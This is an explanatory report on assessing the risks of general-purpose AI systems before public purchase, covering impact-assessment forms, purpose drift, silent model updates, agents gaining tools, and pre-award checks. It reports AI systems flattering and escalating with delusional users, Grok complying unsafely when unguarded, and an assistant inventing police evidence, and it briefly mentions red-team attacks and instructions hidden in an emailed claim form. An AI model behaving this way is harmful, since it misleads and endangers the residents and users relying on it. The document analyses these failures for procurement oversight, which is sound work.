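# Can the risks of a general-purpose AI system be assessed before purchase, when its uses are not yet fixed?

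## What does a risk assessment before purchase take for granted?

An impact assessment is a documented study of whom a system may affect, how, and what its owner will do about it. Public bodies in Canada and the United States must complete one before they use certain AI systems, and a buyer has good reason to start before signing the contract, while it can still decide not to buy. The method suits a product with one purpose. A general-purpose system is an AI product built on a model that can do many different tasks, so the user, rather than the maker, decides what it is for. An organisation may discover many of those uses only months after buying the system.

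### Where the practice came from

Impact assessment began with the environment. The International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), in *IA Law, Policies, and Practice*, dates its institutional start to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The core idea is still that a potentially harmful activity should be scrutinized before it proceeds. Early assessments typically covered something like a dam or a road, with a site and a set of drawings.

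Clarke's (2009) history of privacy impact assessment found that the concept emerged and matured between 1995 and 2005, with the environmental impact statement as one of its main precursors. People affected by major projects had grown cynical about statements that glossed over problems. The newer term, "assessment", shifted the emphasis from the final document to the process of consultation, publication and review. *Privacy Impact Assessments*, a guide from the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), says an institution should go through that process while it is still deciding whether to adopt a system.

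Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report*, proposed a framework for public agencies to assess the impact of algorithms, and likened it to environmental assessment. Canada's government made its own version compulsory for automated decision systems in April 2019 (Kaye 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*) and has revised it repeatedly. According to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability*, part of the method's appeal is that it combines an account of a system's harms with a way to identify who must remedy them.

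Clarke defines impact assessment in general as "the identification of future consequences of a current or proposed action". The definition assumes that somebody has an action to propose.

### What a typical form contains

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about safeguards. Officials describe the project and the reasons for automation, the system and its algorithm, the decision the system will make or support, the likely effects on people, and the data. Each answer carries points, and the total places the project at one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact. The level determines which safeguards the department must put in place.

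The director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives US federal agencies a shorter list in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025). An agency must state the AI's intended purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data and its fitness for that purpose, and the potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. It must also include a timetable for reassessment, a cost analysis, an independent reviewer's findings and the signature of the person who accepts the risk.

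The two lists differ in length and wording, but both essentially require a signature and answers to five questions: what the system is for, what data goes into it, whom it affects, what could go wrong for them, and which safeguards apply.

Almost every answer in a risk assessment depends on a defined use. A use case is one specific task, in one setting, for which an organisation uses an AI system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), which gives instructions for a yearly list of federal AI uses, defines it as a "specific scenario" and requires agencies to write down what problem the AI is intended to solve. An intended purpose is the use for which the maker says a system is meant, including its context and conditions. The EU AI Act gives this term legal force. US agencies, however, write the purpose themselves when they fill in an assessment.

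The Canadian scoring shows how much hangs on the use. The risk questions can yield up to 169 points. The sections on the system and the algorithm, which come closest to describing the product itself, account for 17 and 15 of these, or about 19 per cent together. The section on effects carries 52 points and the section on data 55. There is also a rule for gaps: an official who does not know an answer must select the option with the lowest score. On a question about risk, that treats the unknown as the mildest possibility, so a system with no settled use would tend to come out as low-impact for want of information. (On the safeguard questions the rule works against the department, since points there count in its favour.)

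### Where the assessment falls in a purchase

A public purchase usually runs through five stages. The organisation first states a need, then researches what suppliers offer. In the tender, it publishes its requirements and invites bids, sometimes after a questionnaire that screens out unsuitable suppliers. It awards the contract to the bid that best meets the published criteria. It then manages the contract by checking delivery, agreeing changes, and eventually renewing or ending it.

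*Buying AI* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2024) argues that procurement gives councils an important chance to question suppliers about the social effects of their products. However, *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), which draws on interviews with people involved in AI purchases by English councils, found that buyers must show due regard to regulation, run a fair tender and secure social value, often without key information about the data or the inner workings of the product. The study covered only purchases that answer a local need and excluded AI upgrades to technology that councils already had. Even so, interviewees said that some teams were buying AI because of pressure to innovate, save money and not be left behind. A purchase that starts from such pressure may skip the first stage.

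US agencies must complete their assessment before they deploy a high-impact use (defined below). Canadian departments fill in their form at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Neither country ties the assessment to the signing of a contract. When a product has one job, its purchase and use are close enough in time for one assessment to cover both. With a general-purpose system, months or years may pass between the purchase and each new use.

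### A fraud tool and an office assistant

Suppose a council buys a tool that scores benefit claims for the likelihood of fraud. Its purpose is to pick out the claims that officers should examine first. The data consists of claim forms, payment records and the results of past investigations. The people affected are the claimants, and the council knows who they are. The main harm is also plain. The tool may flag honest people and delay their payments, and do so more often for some groups than others. As safeguards, an officer can review each flag, the claimant can appeal, and the council can compare error rates between groups.

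An assessor who knows how a system will be used can still misjudge its risks. North Tyneside Council used a predictive system, since discontinued, to check benefit claims. The system wrongly marked some low-risk claims as high-risk, and the Ada Lovelace Institute attributes the harm in this and similar cases to the quality of the data and the design of the algorithm. An assessor with a defined use in mind at least knows to look for these faults.

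Suppose the same council licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Its stated purpose would be "to help people with their work", which rules out almost nothing. The data is whatever staff type in or connect, which might be the minutes of a meeting today and a child's case file next week. The people affected are the staff and anyone whose affairs they handle, so in effect every resident. The harms range from a clumsy memo to a faulty summary that leads to a family losing its housing. Human review is the obvious safeguard, but how closely an employee needs to read the output, and what they must know to spot an error, depends on the task. A right of appeal needs a decision to appeal against, and nobody has named one. Whoever signs the assessment form is therefore also accepting the risk of uses it doesn't list.

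Canadian officials must also explain how they will keep a system confined to the client needs they have identified. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form for a tool that helps officers decide which employment insurance claims to focus on, they pointed to the Treasury Board's approval process and random manual spot checks. It is hard to see what the council could write about its assistant, which it bought for its versatility.

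US policy distinguishes the two purchases by their use. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, even if a human makes the decision. Vought lists purposes that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including detecting fraudulent use of government services. An agency that thinks the presumption is wrong in a particular case must give its chief AI officer written reasons.

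Most uses of the assistant are low-impact. OMB lists widespread uses that agencies may report collectively, including first drafts of documents, summaries of lengthy reports, computer code and the sorting of incoming email. But if a caseworker has the same assistant summarise a claimant's file and relies mainly on that summary to stop a payment, the use very probably counts as high-impact, and the agency would have to do a full assessment.

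The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) made a similar distinction in federal recruitment. It applied Vought's test in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* and noted that not every use of AI in hiring is presumed to be high-impact. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM thinks uses that support the evaluation of applicants, or quality control before a job offer, are probably not high-impact.

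### Why a general-purpose system has no task of its own

The fraud tool and the assistant differ because of how developers train their models. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) describe the older kind of training as starting from a task. For a fraud tool, the developer would collect past claims, label each one as fraudulent or honest, and adjust the model until it reproduces the labels. The developer would then test the model on labelled claims held back from training. The task therefore determines the training data, the test and the measure of success.

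The developer of a general-purpose model starts with a large body of text and no specific task. The developer hides words in the text and trains the model to fill them in. This is called self-supervision because the text supplies the correct answers. To succeed across millions of unrelated passages, the model has to form an internal representation of how words relate, which turns out to be useful for translation, summaries, code and much else that nobody trained it to do. Developers usually train the model further, for example on human ratings of its answers. Wang and colleagues argue that these later steps do not change the model's general character, and that its original builders need not know what others will adapt it for. The EU AI Act also defines a general-purpose model by its generality, as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks".

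A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. A system is the product built around the model, including its user interface, standing instructions, filters and connections to the organisation's files. An agent is a general-purpose system that takes actions through tools and accounts over many steps, as well as answering. The same model can be part of an assistant that drafts a letter and an agent that looks up the address and sends the letter.

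*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) treats agents as a special case of general-purpose systems and draws two consequences for public bodies. With a general-purpose system, an outside supplier does the training and much of the design, so the public body can no longer fully inspect or control them. With an agent, oversight also shifts from checking whether a single output is correct to checking whether a whole course of action stays within bounds. Both make the form harder to fill in, because the buyer has less to report about the data behind the model and, for an agent, must consider sequences of actions as well as answers.

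### The question for the buyer

Staff, supplier updates and new permissions can add uses after the purchase, and organisations can deal with these in four ways. In a one-off assessment, the organisation assesses the system once, before purchase or first use, and does not reopen the assessment. Under continuous reassessment, it repeats the assessment on a schedule, or whenever monitoring shows a change, for as long as it uses the system. A capability-triggered review starts when the system becomes able, or receives permission, to do something it could not do before. A use register, also called an inventory, is a list the organisation maintains of how it uses its AI systems.

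How much work a one-off assessment leaves for the other three depends on which risks the system has whatever its use, and which arise only once somebody has chosen a use.

Vought makes a similar distinction. The memorandum defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks that arise from a decision or action in which AI played a part, such as unfairness or danger to safety. The definition excludes the privacy, security and confidentiality of the data that goes into a model. A buyer can look into much of this without knowing any use cases, such as where the supplier stores what staff type and whether it trains models on that text.

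Wang and colleagues would put little weight on what the uses have in common. The same model can screen job applicants, write children's stories or draft legal documents, and each use raises its own concerns. They argue that these uses mostly share technical properties, such as the size of the model, which are often poor proxies for harm. This is persuasive as an argument about what regulators should target. It fits a buyer less well, because a buyer also has to care about its own data and its dependence on one supplier, and those concerns come with the product.

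Many risks depend partly on the model and partly on how the buyer uses it. New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot built on outside models, to help business owners with local rules. Rystrøm and colleagues recount that it wrongly told users that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Models of this type tend to produce fluent falsehoods, and the city could have looked for this tendency before buying. Unlawful advice about wages became a risk only when the city decided that the chatbot should answer legal questions.

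## How do a system's uses and risks change after it is bought?

An official could have assessed New York City's decision about the MyCity chatbot before the chatbot went live. But many later uses of a general-purpose system start without anyone making such a decision. Purpose drift happens when a system is put to uses after purchase that its assessment did not cover. The risks can also change while the use stays the same, for example when the supplier replaces the model behind the product.

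There are five main routes, and they differ a good deal in how likely the buyer is to notice.

| What happens | Who causes it | Who can see it | Trace the buyer might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff find a new task | The employee | The employee, and an administrator who reads the logs | Often none until an error surfaces |
| The supplier changes the model | The supplier | The supplier, and a buyer who repeats old tests | A release note or new version name, or nothing |
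| An AI feature appears in software the buyer already has | The supplier, sometimes with an administrator's consent | Anyone who uses the software | A new button, but no new purchase |
| An assistant gains tools, data connections or permissions | Usually the buyer's administrator | The administrator | A changed setting and a record of access |
| Advice becomes the main basis of a decision | The people who decide | Someone who compares the advice with the decisions | None in the software |

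### Staff find new tasks

An employee can use a general assistant for a new task just by typing a different request. This requires no new software, and the product looks the same afterwards. If the organisation keeps logs, an administrator could find the new use there, but only by reading what staff wrote. When someone pastes the assistant's text into a report, there is usually nothing to show where it came from.

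Intelligence from West Midlands Police, in England, helped to justify banning supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham in November 2025. It cited a past match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. According to The Guardian's *West Midlands police chief apologises after AI error* (2026), the chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told members of parliament that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from one person's Google search. He later apologised and attributed the invented match to Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* adds that he made this correction weeks after repeated denials.

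The force suspended Copilot, according to an incident database summary, *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (OECD, 2026). A parliamentary committee then found that the tool had led to further inaccurate evidence, as reported in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban* (Harris, 2026). By then, the affair had forced Guildford out.

The head of a police force can be wrong about whether the force uses AI at all, so a central assessor has little hope of listing its uses from the top down. This use came to light because members of parliament were investigating a contested decision. It would probably have gone unnoticed if Copilot's contribution had been accurate.

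A count by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives some idea of how common new uses are. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) compares the lists of AI uses that 11 agencies submitted for 2023 and 2024. Listed uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 to 282, while the total for all AI roughly doubled. About 61 per cent of the generative uses supported the agencies' internal work, such as improving written communications, finding information and summarising reports. Another 15 per cent were in government services and 9 per cent in health and medicine.

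The ninefold rise overstates the growth in actual use. For 84 of the 282 entries, the agency had only documented a need and some requirements, and another 75 were still in acquisition or development. The remaining 123 included systems that agencies were testing or had retired. GAO also found quality problems in the lists but judged the lists reliable enough for a general overview.

A more important limit here is that the lists contain only the uses an agency knows about and reports, so they cannot show how often employees give an approved assistant an unapproved task or use a personal account instead. A list based on Guildford's first answers to parliament, for example, would have had no entry for Copilot. The GAO figures are therefore good evidence that agencies planned many more uses within a year, but weak evidence about purpose drift.

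Six of the 12 agencies that GAO questioned (the 11 plus the Department of Defense) said they had difficulty keeping their policies on appropriate use up to date. Energy Department officials found it hard to write a policy that fully defines what the technology can and cannot do.

The number of people who could find new uses is also growing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced an agreement with the US General Services Administration that waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month for eligible federal, state, local and tribal governments. An office that pays nothing for a licence has less reason to record how it plans to use it.

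### The supplier changes the model

Most buyers use a general-purpose model through the supplier's servers, so the supplier can change it without touching the buyer's computers. The supplier may replace the model, train it further, or change only the parts around it, such as the standing instructions, the safety filters or the routing that determines which model answers a request.

Some of these changes are public. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 models for government work through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had federal security authorisation. An agency that already had the product could get a new model without a new purchase.

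Other changes are harder to see. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title term for changes that materially affect what users experience but are not publicly disclosed. They scored nine model providers on what outsiders could learn from their documentation and ordinary access. Eight kept a public record of changes, but these records mostly covered new models and prices. Only three or four (the paper gives both figures) documented changes in the behaviour of an existing version. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one tested in the provider's published safety evaluation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used a single model name for ten documented releases over nineteen months.

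The scoring depended on one person's judgement, although a co-author audited the evidence. It also measured disclosure rather than how much the models' behaviour changes, which other researchers have tested directly.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) traces research on model drift to Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. When they asked the same version the same questions twice, the answers differed in 2.8 and 7.0 per cent of cases. A buyer that repeats a test can therefore expect some variation even if the supplier has changed nothing.

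*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares its own October 2025 results for GPT-5 with results another project obtained in August under the same model name. The tests simulated long conversations in which a user drifts towards delusional beliefs, and counted harmful replies, such as flattery and escalation, against helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting professional help. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o, an older model, scored about the same both times, so a difference in test procedure is a less likely explanation. But the comparison used only 14 opening prompts and an AI model as the grader, so it is better evidence that something changed than of how much.

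This particular change was for the better, and a buyer might welcome it. The earlier assessment would be out of date all the same.

Some suppliers let customers "pin" a model by requesting one fixed version by name. Pinning helps, but the model's answers can still change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a shift under a pinned name. One component of the bias it measured halved while a related one stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The paper notes that no setting available to customers fixes the supplier's serving software.

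Faults in that software can have similar effects. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic on three bugs that affected its Claude Sonnet 4 model in 2025. One misrouted up to 16 per cent of requests, and another inserted stray characters into the output. Customers were still using the same connection and model name.

### AI arrives in software the buyer already has

Suppose a council bought case-management software five years ago, and a routine update adds a button that summarises case files. The council has issued no new tender and signed no new contract, so nothing prompts an assessment. Caseworkers may well find the button before the person responsible for risk has read the release notes. If someone asks, an administrator may be able to switch the feature off.

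There are few documented cases of this route, and the argument for taking it seriously rests more on how software updates work than on evidence of harm.

The US military's GenAI.mil platform suggests how many people a single addition to existing software can reach. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join the platform, which 3 million civilian and military personnel use. The example is imperfect because the platform already offered AI from other companies and the military knew what it was adding.

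### An assistant gains tools and permissions

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer writes a program that gives the model a list of tools and checks its output for requests to use them. The program runs the requested tool, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the program stops it.

An assistant can therefore become an agent through a change of settings. If an administrator connects the council's assistant to the email system and lets it send messages, the same model that used to draft replies can now send them. The administrator knows about the change and the system probably records it, but the person who signed the risk assessment may not be told.

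There are also few published accounts of an organisation turning an approved assistant into an agent in this way. There is much more research on the related question of how much prompts, tools and surrounding software add to what a model can do.

A few solved examples in the prompt show the model what kind of answer the user wants. An instruction to reason step by step makes it write out intermediate results, which it can then use. A search tool supplies facts that were missing from its training, and a separate checking program can pick the best of many attempts. None of these methods requires changing the model, although developers sometimes train it a little further so that it uses a tool well.

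In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure such improvements on a common scale called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* reaches a certain score once developers add an enhancement. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation *C′* to reach the same score, the gain is *C′/C*. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much as five times the training computation would.

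Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some exceeded 20. Step-by-step reasoning had a gain above 9 on many tests without further training, though each answer cost about ten times as much to produce. The team based its estimates on other researchers' published results, ran no experiments of its own, and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often specific to one kind of task.

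Since then, researchers have run controlled comparisons in which they keep the model fixed and change the surrounding software, known as a scaffold or harness. Their results vary widely.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions that require skills such as browsing the web and reading files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst. That gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and counting those runs as failures halves it to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 was about 6 points. One scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the differences. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold, but the data did not support this.

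In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long workflows in several languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92 per cent of tasks with one of four harnesses and 70 per cent with another. The success rate of GLM-5.1 varied by less than one percentage point across the same four.

The evidence from programming is more mixed. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among comparable models. They cite a coding test on which Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 45.9 to 55.4 per cent after a change of harness. But *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which used a revised version of that test, attributes only 0.3 per cent of the variation in which tasks were solved to the harness and 2.7 per cent to the model. Most of the variation it could explain came from the tasks.

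*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) likewise found differences of only 0 to 8 points between harnesses, most of them small enough to be due to chance in a test of 50 tasks. However, one harness used about 40 times as much text per solved task as another. *BankerToolBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in investment-banking work, where the harness had a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time.

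The kind of task explains some of the disagreement. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a more elaborate harness helped less with routine code repair as models improved. In one model family, its advantage fell from about 6 points to under 3. On the harder job of writing a whole program, a package of tools, planning aids and specialised helper agents raised two strong models' scores by 7.4 and 6.2 points. Some additions did harm, such as compressing the record of earlier steps to save space, which lowered both models' scores by about 4 to 5 points when tested alone.

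These recent studies also compare one working agent with another, so the model has tools in every condition. A buyer that connects a chat assistant to its files and email gives it several tools where it had few or none. Small differences between harnesses therefore offer little reassurance about the effect of adding tools. Davidson and colleagues' estimates are more relevant to that change, but they concern much older models.

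Giving a system a new permission also changes the risk, even if the model's skills and benchmark scores stay the same. A bad email wastes someone's time if the assistant can only draft it, but may disclose a resident's medical details if the assistant can also send it.

### Advice becomes the main basis of a decision

The way a system is used can change even when its software, permissions and written procedures stay the same. An official may check an AI assistant's recommendations carefully at first, then only glance at them once the first fifty have proved sound or the caseload has doubled. Once officials rely mainly on the output, the use may count as high-impact under Vought's memorandum, though it would be hard to say exactly when that happened.

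Rystrøm and colleagues point out that identical algorithms can have different results in different organisations, depending on the goals and capacities of the people who use them. A manager could look for growing reliance on the assistant by comparing its advice with the final decisions, but a rising rate of agreement could also mean that the advice had improved.

There is little evidence of this slow shift in how general assistants are used. In the best-documented case of a general assistant's output driving official decisions, the change was abrupt. In 2025, staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars and writers. They gave ChatGPT short project descriptions and asked whether each project related at all to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to the ruling quoted in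 Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros*, a DOGE staff member then copied ChatGPT's rationales into the final spreadsheets that identified grants for termination.

The government cancelled more than 1,400 NEH grants, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. In May 2026 a federal judge, Colleen McMahon, ruled the mass termination unlawful. According to SDNY Blog, the court found that DOGE officials had held decisive authority over which grants to end and that the process departed sharply from the agency's established review.

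Bloomberg Government reports that ChatGPT's yes-or-no classifications served as grounds for withdrawing over $100 million. The spreadsheets included both its rationales and recommendations from the agency's own staff, so ChatGPT did not make these decisions alone. Under questioning in the lawsuit, the lead DOGE investigators admitted that they had used ChatGPT to choose grants for termination.

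## What can a buyer check before signing?

An organisation cannot know everything its staff will do with a general assistant, but much about the product stays the same whatever they do. The supplier stores their text in the same place and for the same length of time. The assistant will also tend to make the same sorts of mistake until the supplier changes the model.

If a buyer finds a serious fault before signing, it can choose another supplier or buy nothing. After signing, it has paid for licences, its staff come to rely on the product, and the supplier has less reason to answer awkward questions. The strongest case for assessing a general-purpose system before purchase is that a single check can protect every later use, including those nobody has thought of yet.

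### Risks that come with the product

A buyer can look into at least six kinds of risk without knowing what staff will use the system for.

| Risk | What the buyer can check | Who would normally check it |
|---|---|---|
| Data handling | Where the supplier keeps text and files, for how long, who can read them, and whether it trains models on them | Privacy officer and lawyers |
| Security | Existing authorisations, access controls, results of test attacks | Security team or an outside assessor |
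| Dependence on other companies | Who makes the model, who runs the servers, and what happens if either withdraws | Procurement and IT staff |
| Poor documentation | Whether the supplier can describe its training data, tests and known limits | Technical staff |
| Known failure patterns | Published incidents, other customers' experience, the buyer's own trials | Technical staff and future users |
| Help with misuse | Whether the model goes along with harmful requests | Specialist testers, often at the supplier or a central agency |

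Data handling is the easiest place to start, because the supplier's terms should cover most of it. In memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Vought (2025) told US federal agencies to involve their senior privacy officials while still defining what they need. A separate memorandum, M-25-21, covers the use of AI.

A vendor with good terms may still have poor practices. In *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in Classified Systems*, US Senator Warren told the defense secretary that hundreds of thousands of private conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had turned up on Google. A leak like that is a danger however a product is used, but it does more damage if staff have typed in medical records than if they wanted help with a speech.

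Federal agencies assess security through a formal procedure called an authorisation to operate, in which an official reviews the security of an information system and accepts the risk that remains. Under M-25-22, an AI system needs this authorisation before deployment, which may be well after the contract is awarded. In September 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole federal government, agreed a price of 42 cents for agencies that wanted Grok 4, according to FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*. GSA (2025) said the deal included an "upgrade path" to versions aligned with FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. An agency could apparently buy Grok first and move to a FedRAMP-aligned version later. A more cautious buyer can accept bids only for products that already have the authorisation it needs.

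A buyer's existing contracts partly determine how much it depends on other companies. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, explained in FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech* that GSA reaches commercial models through the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Not every agency has contracts with all three, and an agency that relies on one service has fewer alternatives if that service loses a model. Vought suggests that agencies could favour bidders who disclose their subcontractors and make it easy to move data and models elsewhere.

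A supplier's inability to document its product is useful information for a buyer before signing. The Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok during the Biden administration, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with the decision said that the sources of the training data were hard to trace and that xAI had not done enough red-teaming, which means attacking its own model to find weaknesses.

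Many buyers do not seem to press for such information. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. Boilerplate made up 77 per cent of the provisions, while 5.3 per cent dealt with transparency, 3.0 per cent with cybersecurity and 2.4 per cent with fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a rough measure, since one well-written clause may be enough. The analysis recommends that states require a fact sheet from each AI supplier before awarding or renewing a contract.

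### Testing a model before anyone has chosen a use

How a model fails and whether it helps with misuse are harder to check from documents, so someone has to test it. GSA tests whole "families" of models. Its testers run a model first without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then with an ordinary one, and finally with a "negative" one. They measure, among other things, how well the model withstands attacks and whether it produces hate speech. A safety board considers the results.

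Few councils could afford to do this themselves, but a central body can test once for many buyers. GSA also runs a platform, USAi, where federal employees can try several models before their agency decides what to buy. GSA has since announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will help it choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The two also plan to write checklists for other agencies.

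The results of such testing depend heavily on the test conditions, as the case of Grok shows. In the summer of 2025 the chatbot posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler replies on the social network X, apparently after someone changed its system prompt. GSA's safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the problem. A GSA official told FedScoop that the agency then judged Grok 4 usable within the team's guidelines. The 42-cent deal followed.

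By February 2026, however, The Wall Street Journal reported, a GSA team had circulated a report to senior officials describing "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". GSA had kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns. The report may be compatible with the earlier judgement, since a model can behave acceptably with safeguards and badly without them. But a buyer who had heard only the earlier judgement would have been much more reassured.

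Buyers also sometimes go ahead despite a warning. In a classified review of several language models in November 2024, the National Security Agency found security concerns in xAI's Grok that it had not found in others, including Anthropic's Claude. This deterred some parts of the Pentagon, but the department still gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

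US officials also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A trait that would be a drawback in an assistant for benefits officers may be an advantage in another job.

### What US agencies must do before an award

M-25-22 applies to contracts from tenders that agencies issued from the end of September 2025, and to older contracts when an agency uses an option to renew or extend them. It exempts intelligence agencies and national security systems. The steps before an award are as follows.

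1. The agency should bring together staff with different expertise, such as security, privacy, law and budgeting, to draw up a first list of risks. It must identify "reasonably foreseeable use cases" for the system. As far as practicable, it must also make an initial judgement of whether the system is likely to host high-impact ones.
2. The agency uses that judgement to decide what to ask suppliers during market research. Where practicable, it should seek demonstrations in conditions close to those of real use, including on its own network.
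3. In the tender, when practicable, the agency must disclose whether a planned use is high-impact, or whether one is reasonably likely to arise during the life of the contract. If so, it must tell bidders what documentation it will need from them. This should include enough information for the agency to complete its impact assessment later.
4. When comparing bids, the agency must test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable", so that it understands what they can and cannot do. It should consider whether to build a test environment on its own network.
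5. Before choosing a winner, the agency should go through the proposals again for new risks, and for anything that could make it hard to comply with the rules on high-impact uses.

Most of these duties are qualified. An agency short of time can decide that testing is not practicable, and the final check for new risks is only recommended ("should"). The duty to identify foreseeable uses has no such qualification.

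### From the purpose of a system to its possible uses

The council that licensed an assistant "to help people with their work" could say almost nothing about what it was for. Under M-25-22, agencies instead ask what a system could be used for, and a buyer can answer that by looking at the work its staff do. The council's benefits caseworkers, housing officers and social workers all make decisions that could seriously affect a resident, and they will all have the assistant on their screens.

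The council would therefore have to conclude that a high-impact use is likely, as would almost any large public body that buys a general assistant for several years. The yes-or-no judgement does little to help a buyer choose between assistants, although it does require a federal agency to ask for better documentation.

The list of uses behind the judgement is more useful than the judgement itself, because the council can ask bidders different questions about each use. If caseworkers may summarise long files, the council can ask how often the product leaves out important facts and whether each sentence of a summary links back to its source. If staff may translate letters with it, the council can test it in the languages its residents speak. If a bidder has no answer, the council may reject the bid or keep that use switched off.

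None of this replaces the later impact assessment, but the agency is more likely to have the information it needs when that time comes.

### How to build a list of foreseeable uses

Vought requires a list but gives no method for making one. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) provides an earlier method, written to help NIST with its voluntary framework for managing AI risks. One aim was to let an organisation assess an underlying AI system without being certain about every specific use.

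In the first half of the method, the organisation looks for beneficial uses beyond the one it originally had in mind, including some that it would not pursue itself but its users might attempt. It can brainstorm, read about what others do with similar systems and study its competitors. In the second half, it looks for both accidental and malicious misuse, using security techniques such as threat modelling and red-teaming. Barrett and colleagues recommend involving operations, policy, ethics and user-experience staff in both halves, adding sales staff for beneficial uses and security staff for misuse.

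The organisation then considers whether each use that people might plausibly attempt needs a risk assessment. If one possible use is sensitive, it can raise the risk of the whole system, even if the original use seems harmless. The organisation can also declare some uses unacceptable or set special conditions for them.

A buyer can adapt this fairly easily. The council might begin by asking staff in its benefits department what they would like help with. They might mention drafting letters, summarising files, looking up rules and translating for claimants. The council could find more uses in the supplier's advertising and in lists published by other public bodies. It should also ask whether caseworkers might let the assistant recommend which payments to stop. Perhaps no one has proposed this, but DOGE set a precedent when it used ChatGPT to pick out grants for termination. As for misuse,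 an employee could search for a neighbour's records, or an outsider could hide instructions for the assistant in an emailed claim form.

The entries in such a list are broad, so one such as "summarise documents" can cover files of very different sensitivity. The list goes out of date when the assistant gains a new tool. It also depends on who draws it up, because managers may know little about the shortcuts caseworkers take when they are busy. Barrett and colleagues recommended revisiting the list at important milestones or at least once a year.

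### What the developer should have done already

The successor to this guidance, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), updates a 2023 version and focuses on the developers of the largest models. Under the profile, developers should identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses even if a model has no specific intended purpose. Their assessments before release should also allow for tools that others may later connect to the model. The profile includes risks that appear only at scale, such as the same error occurring in many important services because they all rely on one model.

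In its division of the work, an organisation should take on the risk tasks for which it has much better information or abilities than others in the supply chain. The developer knows the training data and can run expensive tests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. The buyer knows its staff, its files and the people its decisions affect. Neither can do the other's part well, and a company that builds a product on someone else's model may have trouble with both.

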